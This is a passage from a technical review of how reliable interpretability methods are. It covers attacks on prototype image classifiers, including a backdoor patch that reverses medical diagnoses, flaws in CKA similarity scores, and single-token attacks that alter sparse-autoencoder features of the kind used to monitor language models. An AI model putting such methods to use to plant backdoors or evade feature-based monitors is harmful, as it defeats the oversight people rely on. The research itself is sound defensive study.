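They attacked the last layer before the class scores in CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, using 100 random pairs of images. The altered image received the guide's label in 95% of cases and never kept its own. In a larger test, the remaining distance to the guide averaged 12% of the original distance. The altered image also had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide in 71% to 91% of cases across six networks. In one example, an altered photograph of a car produced almost the same activations as a photograph of a dog, so an explanation based on the nearest stored images would probably have shown dogs.

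Filtering out unusual representations would probably not help, because Sabour and colleagues found that the altered images' representations were typical of those around the guide. The attack worked about as well on a network with random weights, which suggests that the architecture matters more than what the network has learned. It was much weaker against early layers, where about two thirds of the distance to the guide remained. It also often failed on a network further trained on a narrow set of pictures. ProtoPNet is further trained only on birds, so these results may not apply to it.

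### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They searched for noise of at most 8 out of 255 that lowered the similarity there and raised it somewhere else. In one photograph, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had before. The predicted species stayed the same in all their examples. The new explanation is as faithful as the old one, because the stomach's vector is the closest to the prototype, but people can't see the resemblance.

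They tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if any of the five moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34. Any new location counted, even one next to the old one, so these rates may include shifts that a reader would not care about.

Their other experiment involves no attacker. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves barely visible marks. This could happen by accident if a dataset combines pictures from different sources. They tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the original photographs, then repeated the experiment after compressing training photographs at random across all species.

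| Network | Compressed by species, same compression in test | Compressed by species, original test photographs | Compressed at random, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The first two columns differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species. If these make up half of the test set, ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell by about 71 points. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the compression marks, yet the explanations showed heads and wings, so a user would have no reason to suspect that the match depended on anything else. Random compression largely removed the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but it only helps a developer who already suspects compression.

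### Recognising birds by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the model instead of the input. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. ProtoViT compares up to four small patches at once and adds their cosine similarities, so a perfect match scores 4. After training it on birds, they replaced every prototype with the closest match from a set of car photographs and trained the network a little further. They repeated this with photographs of 13 bird species not in the original dataset. The table gives the accuracy on birds, averaged over five runs.

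| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

When a network classified birds using car prototypes, its most important reason for identifying one bird as a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23. Using car prototypes lowered the larger networks' accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, so high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes show what makes a species recognisable. Some matched parts did look alike, since the network often matched blue feathers to blue paintwork and red to red.

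Anyone would notice this deception at once, since a headlight isn't part of a bird. Swapping in other birds would be harder to notice. Baniecki and Biecek also argue that people who see a plausible pair of patches tend to find the similarity they expect.

Their second attack is easier to hide. It plants a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network that other researchers have applied to medical images, so that a small patch in the corner of an image reverses the diagnosis. During training, they penalised differences between the representation of an image with the patch and the original network's representation of the same image without it. On pictures of skin lesions, the patch changed 91.0% of the most vulnerable version's predictions, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. On bone X-rays, the patch worked in 83.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.2%.

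Across all networks, the mismatch with the original representation was on average only 1.3 times as large with the patch as without it. The diagnosis could still change because a single additional prototype may shift the total enough. Looking through the stored prototypes would not reveal the backdoor either, since none of them contains the patch. Some explanations did highlight the patch, however, usually when it was in a particular corner or had a particular design.

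For secure applications, Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts. These models have no prototype pictures to swap, and an unsuitable concept would at least have a name. But Baniecki and Biecek did not test this advantage by attacking such a model.

### Robust training

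Adversarial training, which had mixed effects on heatmaps, makes prototypes harder to move but can reduce accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues used it, their success rate at moving prototypes fell from 99.5% to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% for ResNet-34. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Four years later, *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) still called the combination of adversarial training and prototypes "relatively underexplored".

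The results for sound are more encouraging. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) attacked a prototype network for bird recordings by pushing a recording's representation towards a randomly chosen prototype. The paper's stability score combines how well the predictions hold up under attack with how little the representation moves. With perturbations of 0.1, the score was 0.65 after the better of two kinds of adversarial training, and below 0.49 after ordinary training. Adversarial training also improved classification of recordings unlike the training data, so increasing robustness does not always reduce accuracy.

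However, combining the two measures into one stability score hides which of them was low. After ordinary training, the measure of how little the representation moved never fell below 0.71, even with perturbations of 0.2, while the measure for predictions was already below 0.38 with perturbations of 0.05. Much of the low stability score therefore reflects wrong predictions.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) belongs to a line of work that limits a network's Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that its output can move per unit of change in the input. Such a limit could give a guarantee. By the triangle inequality,

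$$\big|\,\lVert \phi(x')-p\rVert-\lVert \phi(x)-p\rVert\,\big|\;\le\;\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert\;\le\;L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert,$$

so no distance to a prototype can change by more than *L* times the change in the image. But *L* would have to be very small. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 12.2, so guaranteeing that no distance to a prototype changes by more than 0.1 would require an *L* of about 0.008 or less.

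### Tying prototypes to parts

A prototype would be easier to trust if it always matched the same part of the bird and depended only on the region it highlights. To test whether it depends only on that region, *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses a benchmark that makes adversarial changes only outside it and measures how far the highlighted box moves and how much the similarity score drops. Both can change because a vector in the grid may depend on pixels far from its own square. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also alters pixels outside the highlighted region to check whether the heatmap covers everything that affects the prototype.

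*OPAL* (2026) tests the first condition by measuring how consistently a prototype matches the same labelled part across photographs of its species, and whether the match survives perturbations. LucidPPN, another prototype network, was the most consistent method compared, but *OPAL* notes that this may partly be because its training uses masks that outline the parts. Only one of the paper's five datasets has the necessary labels, the same set of 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used.

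*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) combines prototypes with named concepts. For each labelled part in an image, it checks whether any of the ten most similar prototypes has a concept that mentions that part. At least one did for 66% of the labelled parts on birds and 84% on cars. This test is easy to pass by chance because it allows ten attempts. If one concept in ten mentioned wings, ten random picks would include a wing concept 65% of the time, so the figure for birds is hard to interpret without a chance rate.

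Even if a prototype always matches the head, that doesn't show whether colour, shape or compression produced the match. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, suggests changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. It also discusses having a second model describe the similarity in words, but warns that the description may not be faithful to the first model.

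### Asking people

Several groups have tested the doubtful claim about what people recognise in prototypes by asking people directly. In *Tell me why* (2025), participants looked at 50 random images for each prototype and judged which concept the images had in common. One prototype matched a bird's breast in every image, and another matched humans in 82%. A third responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature, which may be an unwanted bias in the dataset. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users flag inconsistent prototypes, which the system then splits. In a test on artificial birds, the system split a prototype that mixed a red wing and a leg into one for both and one for the leg alone.

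How much a user study can show depends on the question it asks. *ProDG* (2026) asks people to rate how similar a prototype and an image look on a scale from 1 to 5, which measures plausibility. *DisParQ* (2026) shows people a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and asks which region, if any, corresponds to the prototype. The correct answer is the region that the model matches, so a high score would show that people can predict the model's matches. With five possible answers, guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

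In *EPIC* (2025), people who saw its explanations agreed with the model's correct predictions significantly more often than chance. This is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who trusted every prediction would also agree with the correct ones.

A good result in any of these studies would not rule out the problem Hoffmann and colleagues found with JPEG files. People could name the part and find the right region in every photograph without noticing the compression marks that determined the predicted species.

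## Similarity scores between the internal representations of networks

A prototype network measures the distance between the representation of one input and a stored vector. Researchers also compare whole sets of representations, either from two networks given the same inputs or from two layers of one network, and summarise the comparison in a single score. A high score suggests that two networks process their inputs alike, so an explanation found for one may also hold for the other. Neuroscientists use similar scores to judge how well a model matches brain recordings.

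Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed a widely used score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They used it to identify networks with too many layers, to show that networks become more alike as they get wider, and to match layers across different architectures. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that CKA reliably matches each layer to its counterpart when two networks differ only in their random starting parameters, while several other scores do not.

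### How linear CKA works

Write *X* for the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and *Y* for the second network's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Versions with other kernels exist, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear one as the near-universal choice.

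CKA can also be computed from the dot products of every pair of rows within each network's matrix. With *n* inputs, these form an *n*-by-*n* table for each network, showing which inputs it represents alike. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long vector. The tables have the same size even if one network has more neurons.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) states that CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or when every activation is multiplied by the same number. Rotation leaves the dot products unchanged, and multiplication scales them all by the same factor, which CKA normalizes away. CKA also ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, but it does change when one direction is stretched more than the others.

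If each network has a single neuron, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two neurons:

$$\text{CKA}(x,y)=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}=r^2.$$

One minus CKA can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose that, among three neurons, the correlation is 0.87 between the first and second, 0.87 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third. One minus CKA is then 0.25 for each of the first two pairs and 0.75 for the last, which is more than the other two combined. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) accordingly lists CKA as not a metric.

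### One input can decide the score

Suppose a neuron outputs +1 for 50 inputs of one class and −1 for 50 inputs of another. An identical copy of the neuron has a CKA of 1 with the original. Now move one of the copy's positive points 100 units further out, from 1 to 101. The copy's average rises from 0 to 1, and the score becomes

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{200^2}{100\times 10{,}200}\approx 0.04.$$

A threshold at zero still separates the classes perfectly, and the other 99 activations are unchanged. Even a move of 10 units lowers the score to 0.55.

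One input can also raise the score. Suppose two neurons each output +1 or −1, and each of the four combinations occurs on 25 of 100 inputs. Their CKA is 0. If both neurons output 101 instead of 1 for a single input, their CKA rises to 0.98, although their signs still match on only half of the inputs. Someone who can choose the inputs for a comparison, and can find one that produces extreme activations, has a lot of control over the result.

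In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) explain this sensitivity to outliers mathematically. They also show that CKA is sensitive to changes that keep the classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can still divide them. They then modified representations to produce CKA values of their choosing, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two networks behave differently. Because they altered the networks on purpose, their results don't show how often ordinary training produces misleading values.

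Harmless differences such as duplicated features and noise also lower the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features alone can push CKA towards zero. If one representation has 100 uncorrelated features of equal strength, and a second has the same features but with one of them repeated 100 times, their CKA is about 0.20, although they hold the same information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that with enough irrelevant noise, CKA between otherwise identical representations falls to at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the noise-free representation and *P* is the number of inputs. With 4 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is 0.02.

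Using too few inputs has the opposite effect. If two networks each have *p* neurons with random, unrelated activations, their CKA on *n* inputs is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*). For 1,000 neurons, this is 0.91 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000. Corrected estimates of CKA exist, but a high value from the plain formula is weak evidence of similarity unless there are many more inputs than neurons.

### Differences that CKA hardly registers

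The principal components of a representation are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, consider two representations that share the same components but have different amounts of spread along each. If the spreads are *a*₁, *a*₂, … and *b*₁, *b*₂, …, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}.$$

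Because the spreads are raised to high powers, the largest ones dominate the score. Suppose a representation has a spread of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others. Deleting those 99 directions removes about half of the total variance and anything the network encoded in them, but the CKA between the original representation and what remains is still 0.995.

Two older measures treat this case differently. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Ding and colleagues square this distance and scale both representations to the same overall size, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Here it is 0.58. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, and averages those correlations. CCA ignores how large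 each direction is, so it still gives a perfect score if the 99 directions shrink to a hundredth of their size instead of vanishing. For the same reason, it gives directions containing mostly noise as much weight as the important ones.

*Contravariance Theory* shows that high linear CKA implies high similarity under a scaled version of Procrustes. The example suggests that CKA has to be extremely close to 1 for this to offer much reassurance.

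### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues judge a measure as one would a medical test. The measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared BERT language models trained from different random seeds. They expected a layer to be close to the same layer in another model. Under a weighted version of CCA called PWCCA, the two versions of layer 7 were farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer to layer 7 than layers 4 or 10 of the same model were. Procrustes could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

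To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a model's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how accurately a probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation, could tell positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy was 80% at first, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the usual distance between models with different random seeds.

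| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

A researcher relying on CKA would therefore have mistaken the damaged representation for one from another training run until the probe's accuracy had fallen by 17 points.

Ding and colleagues then combined the two tests. From a collection of representations, they picked the one with the best accuracy on a task and checked whether the representations farthest from it also differed most in accuracy. The table shows the Spearman correlations for language models.

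| What varied, and the task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, question probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

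Procrustes leads only slightly on average, but in the first four rows it is never more than 0.02 behind the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each fall more than 0.1 behind at least once. For image networks, Procrustes and CKA are about equal.

The fourth row complicates the idea that a good measure should ignore the random seed. Those models did similarly well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from almost 0% to nearly 60%. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to seeds, best predicted these differences. None of the measures was much use in the last two rows, and they were no better at predicting how well image networks would handle corrupted pictures (the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA).

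### High scores without the relevant information

Ding and colleagues removed information from a representation and measured how the score changed. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, instead adjusted synthetic data step by step to make it score as similar as possible to neural recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. They then checked whether the synthetic data encoded the variables that mattered for the animals' task.

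Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic datasets to resemble neural recordings, then tested whether the datasets encoded the variables relevant to the task. Similarity scores near 1 did not guarantee that they did, especially for centered kernel alignment (CKA) and for linear regression, which predicts one set of activations from the other. The paper also derives why CKA is most sensitive to the components with the highest variance. When several measures were optimised at once, some constrained the data more than others, so a high score on one measure can be stronger evidence of similarity than the same score on another.

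Researchers don't train ordinary models of the brain just to raise their CKA, so a high score for such a model may be meaningful. But the score alone can't distinguish the model from synthetic data that lacks the relevant information.

Researchers still draw conclusions about function from CKA. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) compared image networks trained on a small set of especially valuable examples with networks trained on a larger set of less valuable ones. They found that the later layers were more similar to each other in the networks trained on the small set, and infer that these layers add little refinement. They draw a similar conclusion about language models trained for mathematics with a simplified form of reinforcement learning.

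They support the inference with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a representation mainly uses. On CIFAR-10, it was 10.8 for the small set and 28.5 for the large one. However, the two results are not independent, because when fewer directions hold most of the variance, CKA depends on fewer directions and may miss any refinement in the rest. The representation with one large and 99 small directions has a participation ratio of only 3.9. Skipping a late layer and measuring the loss of accuracy would test more directly whether the layer matters.

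### Whether scores agree across datasets

CKA also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed it for every pair of 64 image models on 23 datasets and checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76, so the ranking of pairs largely carried over, but the scores themselves often differed.

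This is the best evidence here that CKA measures something stable about networks. Ciernik and colleagues also found that linear CKA agreed closely with a more local version of CKA and with representational similarity analysis, an older method that compares which inputs each system treats as different. Related measures can fail in the same ways, though, which makes the agreement somewhat less reassuring.

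The consistency was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for models trained to classify labelled images. Rankings from medical images and aircraft photographs differed from those from most other datasets.

Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, they usually did. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. A low CKA between two good classifiers therefore doesn't indicate that either is defective. According to Klabunde and colleagues, it is safer to infer that two networks have different representations when their outputs differ, because the representations must then differ at some layer unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference in outputs.

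### Inputs that isolate what one network responds to

Two networks that use different features can get a high score if those features occur together in the data. Suppose one network sorts fruit by shape and another by colour. If every round fruit in the test photographs is red and every long one is yellow, the two networks can have a CKA of 1.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, tried to remove such coincidences by computing CKA on specially built images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), who use a similar method in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe how to build them. They start with random noise and adjust it until the first network's representation of it is almost the same as its representation of a real photograph. Sabour and colleagues used the same kind of search to give one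 image another's representation, but they also required the result to look like a particular picture.

An image built for the shape network should contain the shape but not necessarily the colour. If the second network depends on colour, it will no longer group these images as the first network does, and CKA will fall. Jones and colleagues concluded that ordinary comparisons overestimate similarity. They also found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust to adversarial inputs.

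*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports the second finding with a related test of whether two networks are unaffected by the same changes to an image. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures were unaffected by largely the same changes. An explanation may therefore transfer more easily between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones.

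### Joining two networks together

Researchers can also pair a similarity score with a test of what the networks do, such as model stitching. This method passes the output of one network's first layers to the last layers of a second network through a small trainable layer, which can only apply a linear transformation and add constants. Everything else stays fixed. If the combined network still works well, the second network's last layers can use the first network's representation.

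This avoids some of CKA's problems, since an outlier or an unimportant direction matters only if it affects the output. But networks can be compatible without relying on the same features. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front network on CIFAR-10 photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. It learned to depend on the pixels and did little better than chance on normal photographs. They joined it to an end network trained on normal photographs, then trained and tested the connecting layer on photographs with the pixels. In the deeper layers, the combined network agreed closely with the end network.

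A likely reason is that the deeper layers of the front network have already determined the class. The connecting layer then only has to convert the front network's representation of "cat" into the other network's, whether the front network based that classification on the cat or on a coloured pixel. Smith and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2025 for connecting layers trained on the correct labels, and Athanasiadis and colleagues found it with other training goals as well.

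To fix this, they train the connecting layer on images built to isolate what the front network responds to, then test it on normal ones. During training, the combined network has to reproduce what the end network does with those images on its own. If the end network doesn't respond to the same features, the connecting layer has nothing useful to learn. With this change, agreement quickly fell to chance for the pixel-dependent front network, but fell much less for a front network that differed from the end network only in its random seed.

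Balogh and Jelasity (2023) had used stitching to argue that robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar. With the remedy, Athanasiadis and colleagues instead found clear incompatibilities between the two types. Pairs of robust networks were the most compatible, in line with Jones and colleagues.

The new test has no independent standard to check it against, because nobody knows how similar two trained networks are. Athanasiadis and colleagues judge it by whether it gives sensible answers in cases like the coloured pixels, where they know what each network learned. They tested only image classifiers, and no single way of training the connecting layer was best for every architecture. The versions that gave the highest agreement in transformers were also more likely to exploit clues that neither network had learned to use.

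## Features read from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Scores such as CKA compare whole representations but don't show what they contain. Individual neurons are hard to interpret too, because many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that features have to share neurons because of superposition, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes as a model encoding more features than its representations have dimensions.

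Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are networks trained to separate features that are mixed together inside a model. An SAE rewrites a representation as a short list of labelled features, and a transcoder does the same for one step of the model's computation. Researchers study these features in place of the model, so their conclusions depend on how closely the SAE or transcoder matches it.

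### How the features are computed and labelled

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation of each token at every layer. If *h* is one of these representations, an SAE computes

$$z=\varphi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector *z* has one value per feature, and there are far more features than dimensions in *h*. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines an SAE for GPT-2, a small language model, with 24,576 features for representations of 768 numbers. The function φ sets most values to zero, so only about 74 of this SAE's features were active on a typical input. Some SAEs use ReLU for φ. Others use TopK, which keeps only the *k* highest values, or JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

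Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in the model's representation space. The reconstruction *ĥ* is a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Developers train the SAE on ordinary text to bring *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping few features active.

This training uses no labels. Afterwards, another language model labels a feature by summarising what the texts that activate it have in common, for example "mold growth and health implications". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists such labels for many open models.

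A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's representation separately. The transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, so TC(*h*) ≈ MLP(*h*), whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) therefore calls the transcoder a functional substitute for the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presented it as a new tool for analysing circuits.

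### What a small error leaves open

The usual evidence that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder matches the part of the model it stands in for is a small average error on ordinary text. This average hardly changes if the error is very large on a few unusual inputs. Feature labels also come from ordinary text, so they too may not hold on unusual inputs. Some researchers compare outputs instead. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) replaced parts of language models with transcoders and checked whether the most probable next token stayed the same, using 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The token stayed the same in 98.7% of cases for the smallest model, and the paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why this model lacked a circuit found in larger ones.

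That conclusion relies on the model assumption that equal predictions mean equal reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an explanation read from a transcoder first of all explains the transcoder, whose readable parts may not match anything in the model even if their outputs agree.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where the right answer is known. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

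$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, *p*, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises *p* and outputs *p*:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The original network has nothing like this feature. It arises because training rewards sparsity, and one active feature is sparser than three. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature gives the correct output (1, 1, 1) for the first three places of *p*. But if the first input falls from 1 to 0.5, the correct output is (0.5, 1, 1), while this feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It makes each output depend on all three inputs, although in the original network each output depends on only one.

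Olah proposes fixing this by penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the real layer. In the example, this removed the false feature but left some others slightly distorted. He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and hold its claims with low confidence. The note shows that a transcoder can have a small error and still use the wrong mechanism, but it does not show how often this happens in a real language model.

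Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once, provide another example with a known answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose true features are known. The SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between its feature directions and the true ones was only 0.465, or an angle of about 62 degrees. The transcoder had an error of only 0.01 and a higher similarity of 0.709, but that still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The paper attributes the difference between the two to the training goal, since an SAE can reconstruct its input using directions that are convenient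 but play no part in the model's computation.

Training for sparsity can also make feature labels unreliable. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one because the two often occur together. For example, a feature labelled "animal" might stay inactive on "dog" because a dog feature already covers it. The reconstruction can still be good, but a reader who sees "animal" inactive will wrongly conclude that the input doesn't mention an animal.

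### Changing a single token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether small changes to a text can change its list of features. They measure the distance between texts by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They assume this roughly tracks the difference in meaning. They compare lists of features by top-*k* overlap.

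Like the attacks on heatmaps, these attacks pushed the features either away from those of the original text or towards those of an unrelated one. Each attack could change only one token, and the results are averaged over all the positions where the change could be made. The tests covered three openly available language models (two sizes of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3) and four sets of short texts, including news headlines and film reviews.

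On the larger Gemma 2 model, with an SAE of about 131,000 features, a single token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20–30%. Attacks that targeted an unrelated text's features nearly doubled the overlap with them. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of features overall, and with about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest values, probably because many of these are dead (no input activates them).

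An overlap of 20–30% is about what two unrelated texts would have. For most models, Li and colleagues used only pairs whose overlap was below 30% before the attack. Because of this selection, typical unrelated texts may overlap more, which would make the attacked lists look even worse.

Edit distance is a weaker part of the experiment, because one token can change the meaning of a short text considerably. In a headline about declining sales, the attack replaced "sales" with "defenses", and the overlap with an unrelated sports headline rose from 27% to 61%. A person would also say that the new headline is no longer about business. In other examples, the new token was a piece of computer code or a foreign word in the middle of an English sentence. It makes sense for a model to represent such a token, which changes the features.

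This objection mostly doesn't apply to synonyms. Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, without searching for harmful replacements. On average, 66% to 73% of the top-*k* features remained, depending on the model and SAE. But no synonym changed the status of any individual feature they tracked, including the most active ones. The features that did change were therefore probably weaker ones, which top-*k* overlap counts as much as the strongest.

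### Whether the model itself stayed the same

Li and colleagues claim that their attacks change the features without notably affecting the model's activations. They base this on probes, each trained to detect one broad concept from the model's representation: whether a prompt is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a review is positive, or whether a text is about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on unaltered texts. After the attacks, the share of texts in which the probe missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the texts.

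This is good evidence that the broad concept survived, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the representation did. A linear probe measures a representation along a single direction, so a change at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the result, however large it is. For example, a headline can still be recognisably about business while everything else about it changes.

The encoding equation also limits how little the representation can have changed. The SAE has no other input, so identical representations would give identical features. Suppose a feature is above its threshold by an amount *t*, and *w* is its row of *W*_enc. To switch it off, the representation has to move by some Δ*h* with

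$$w\cdot\Delta h\le -t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lVert\Delta h\rVert\ge\frac{t}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

If *w* has length 1, a feature 0.1 above its threshold can disappear when the representation moves by 0.1, but a feature 8 above needs a move of at least 8. A low overlap could therefore come from many weak features crossing their thresholds or from a large shift in the model's representation. Distinguishing these requires comparing the size of the shift with how much representations normally differ between texts.

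The wording of the claim changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of the first version, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), referred to the model's outputs, while the version published in 2026 refers to the model's activations. Li and colleagues also checked outputs informally by having the models summarise the altered texts. The new tokens rarely appeared in the summaries, although the summaries sometimes differed.

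These results matter most for someone who uses SAE features to monitor a model. The probe still recognised harmful prompts in cases where the list of features had mostly changed. This is only limited evidence in favour of probes, because the attacks targeted the SAE, and an attack on the probe might have defeated it instead.

### Overlap and the Jaccard index

Ladner and Althoff ran a similar test but measured the result with the Jaccard index, which gives lower numbers for the same lists. If two lists of 20 features have 14 in common, their overlap is 14/20 = 0.70. Together the lists contain 26 different features, so the Jaccard index is 14/26 = 0.54. In general, an overlap of *o* corresponds to a Jaccard index of

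$$J=\frac{o}{2-o}.$$

Percentage overlap and the Jaccard index agree only at 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found 66–73% overlap after a synonym substitution, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.49 to 0.58. An overlap of 25% corresponds to 0.14. Someone who compared their paper with Ladner and Althoff's without converting would think that Ladner and Althoff had found much more fragile features.

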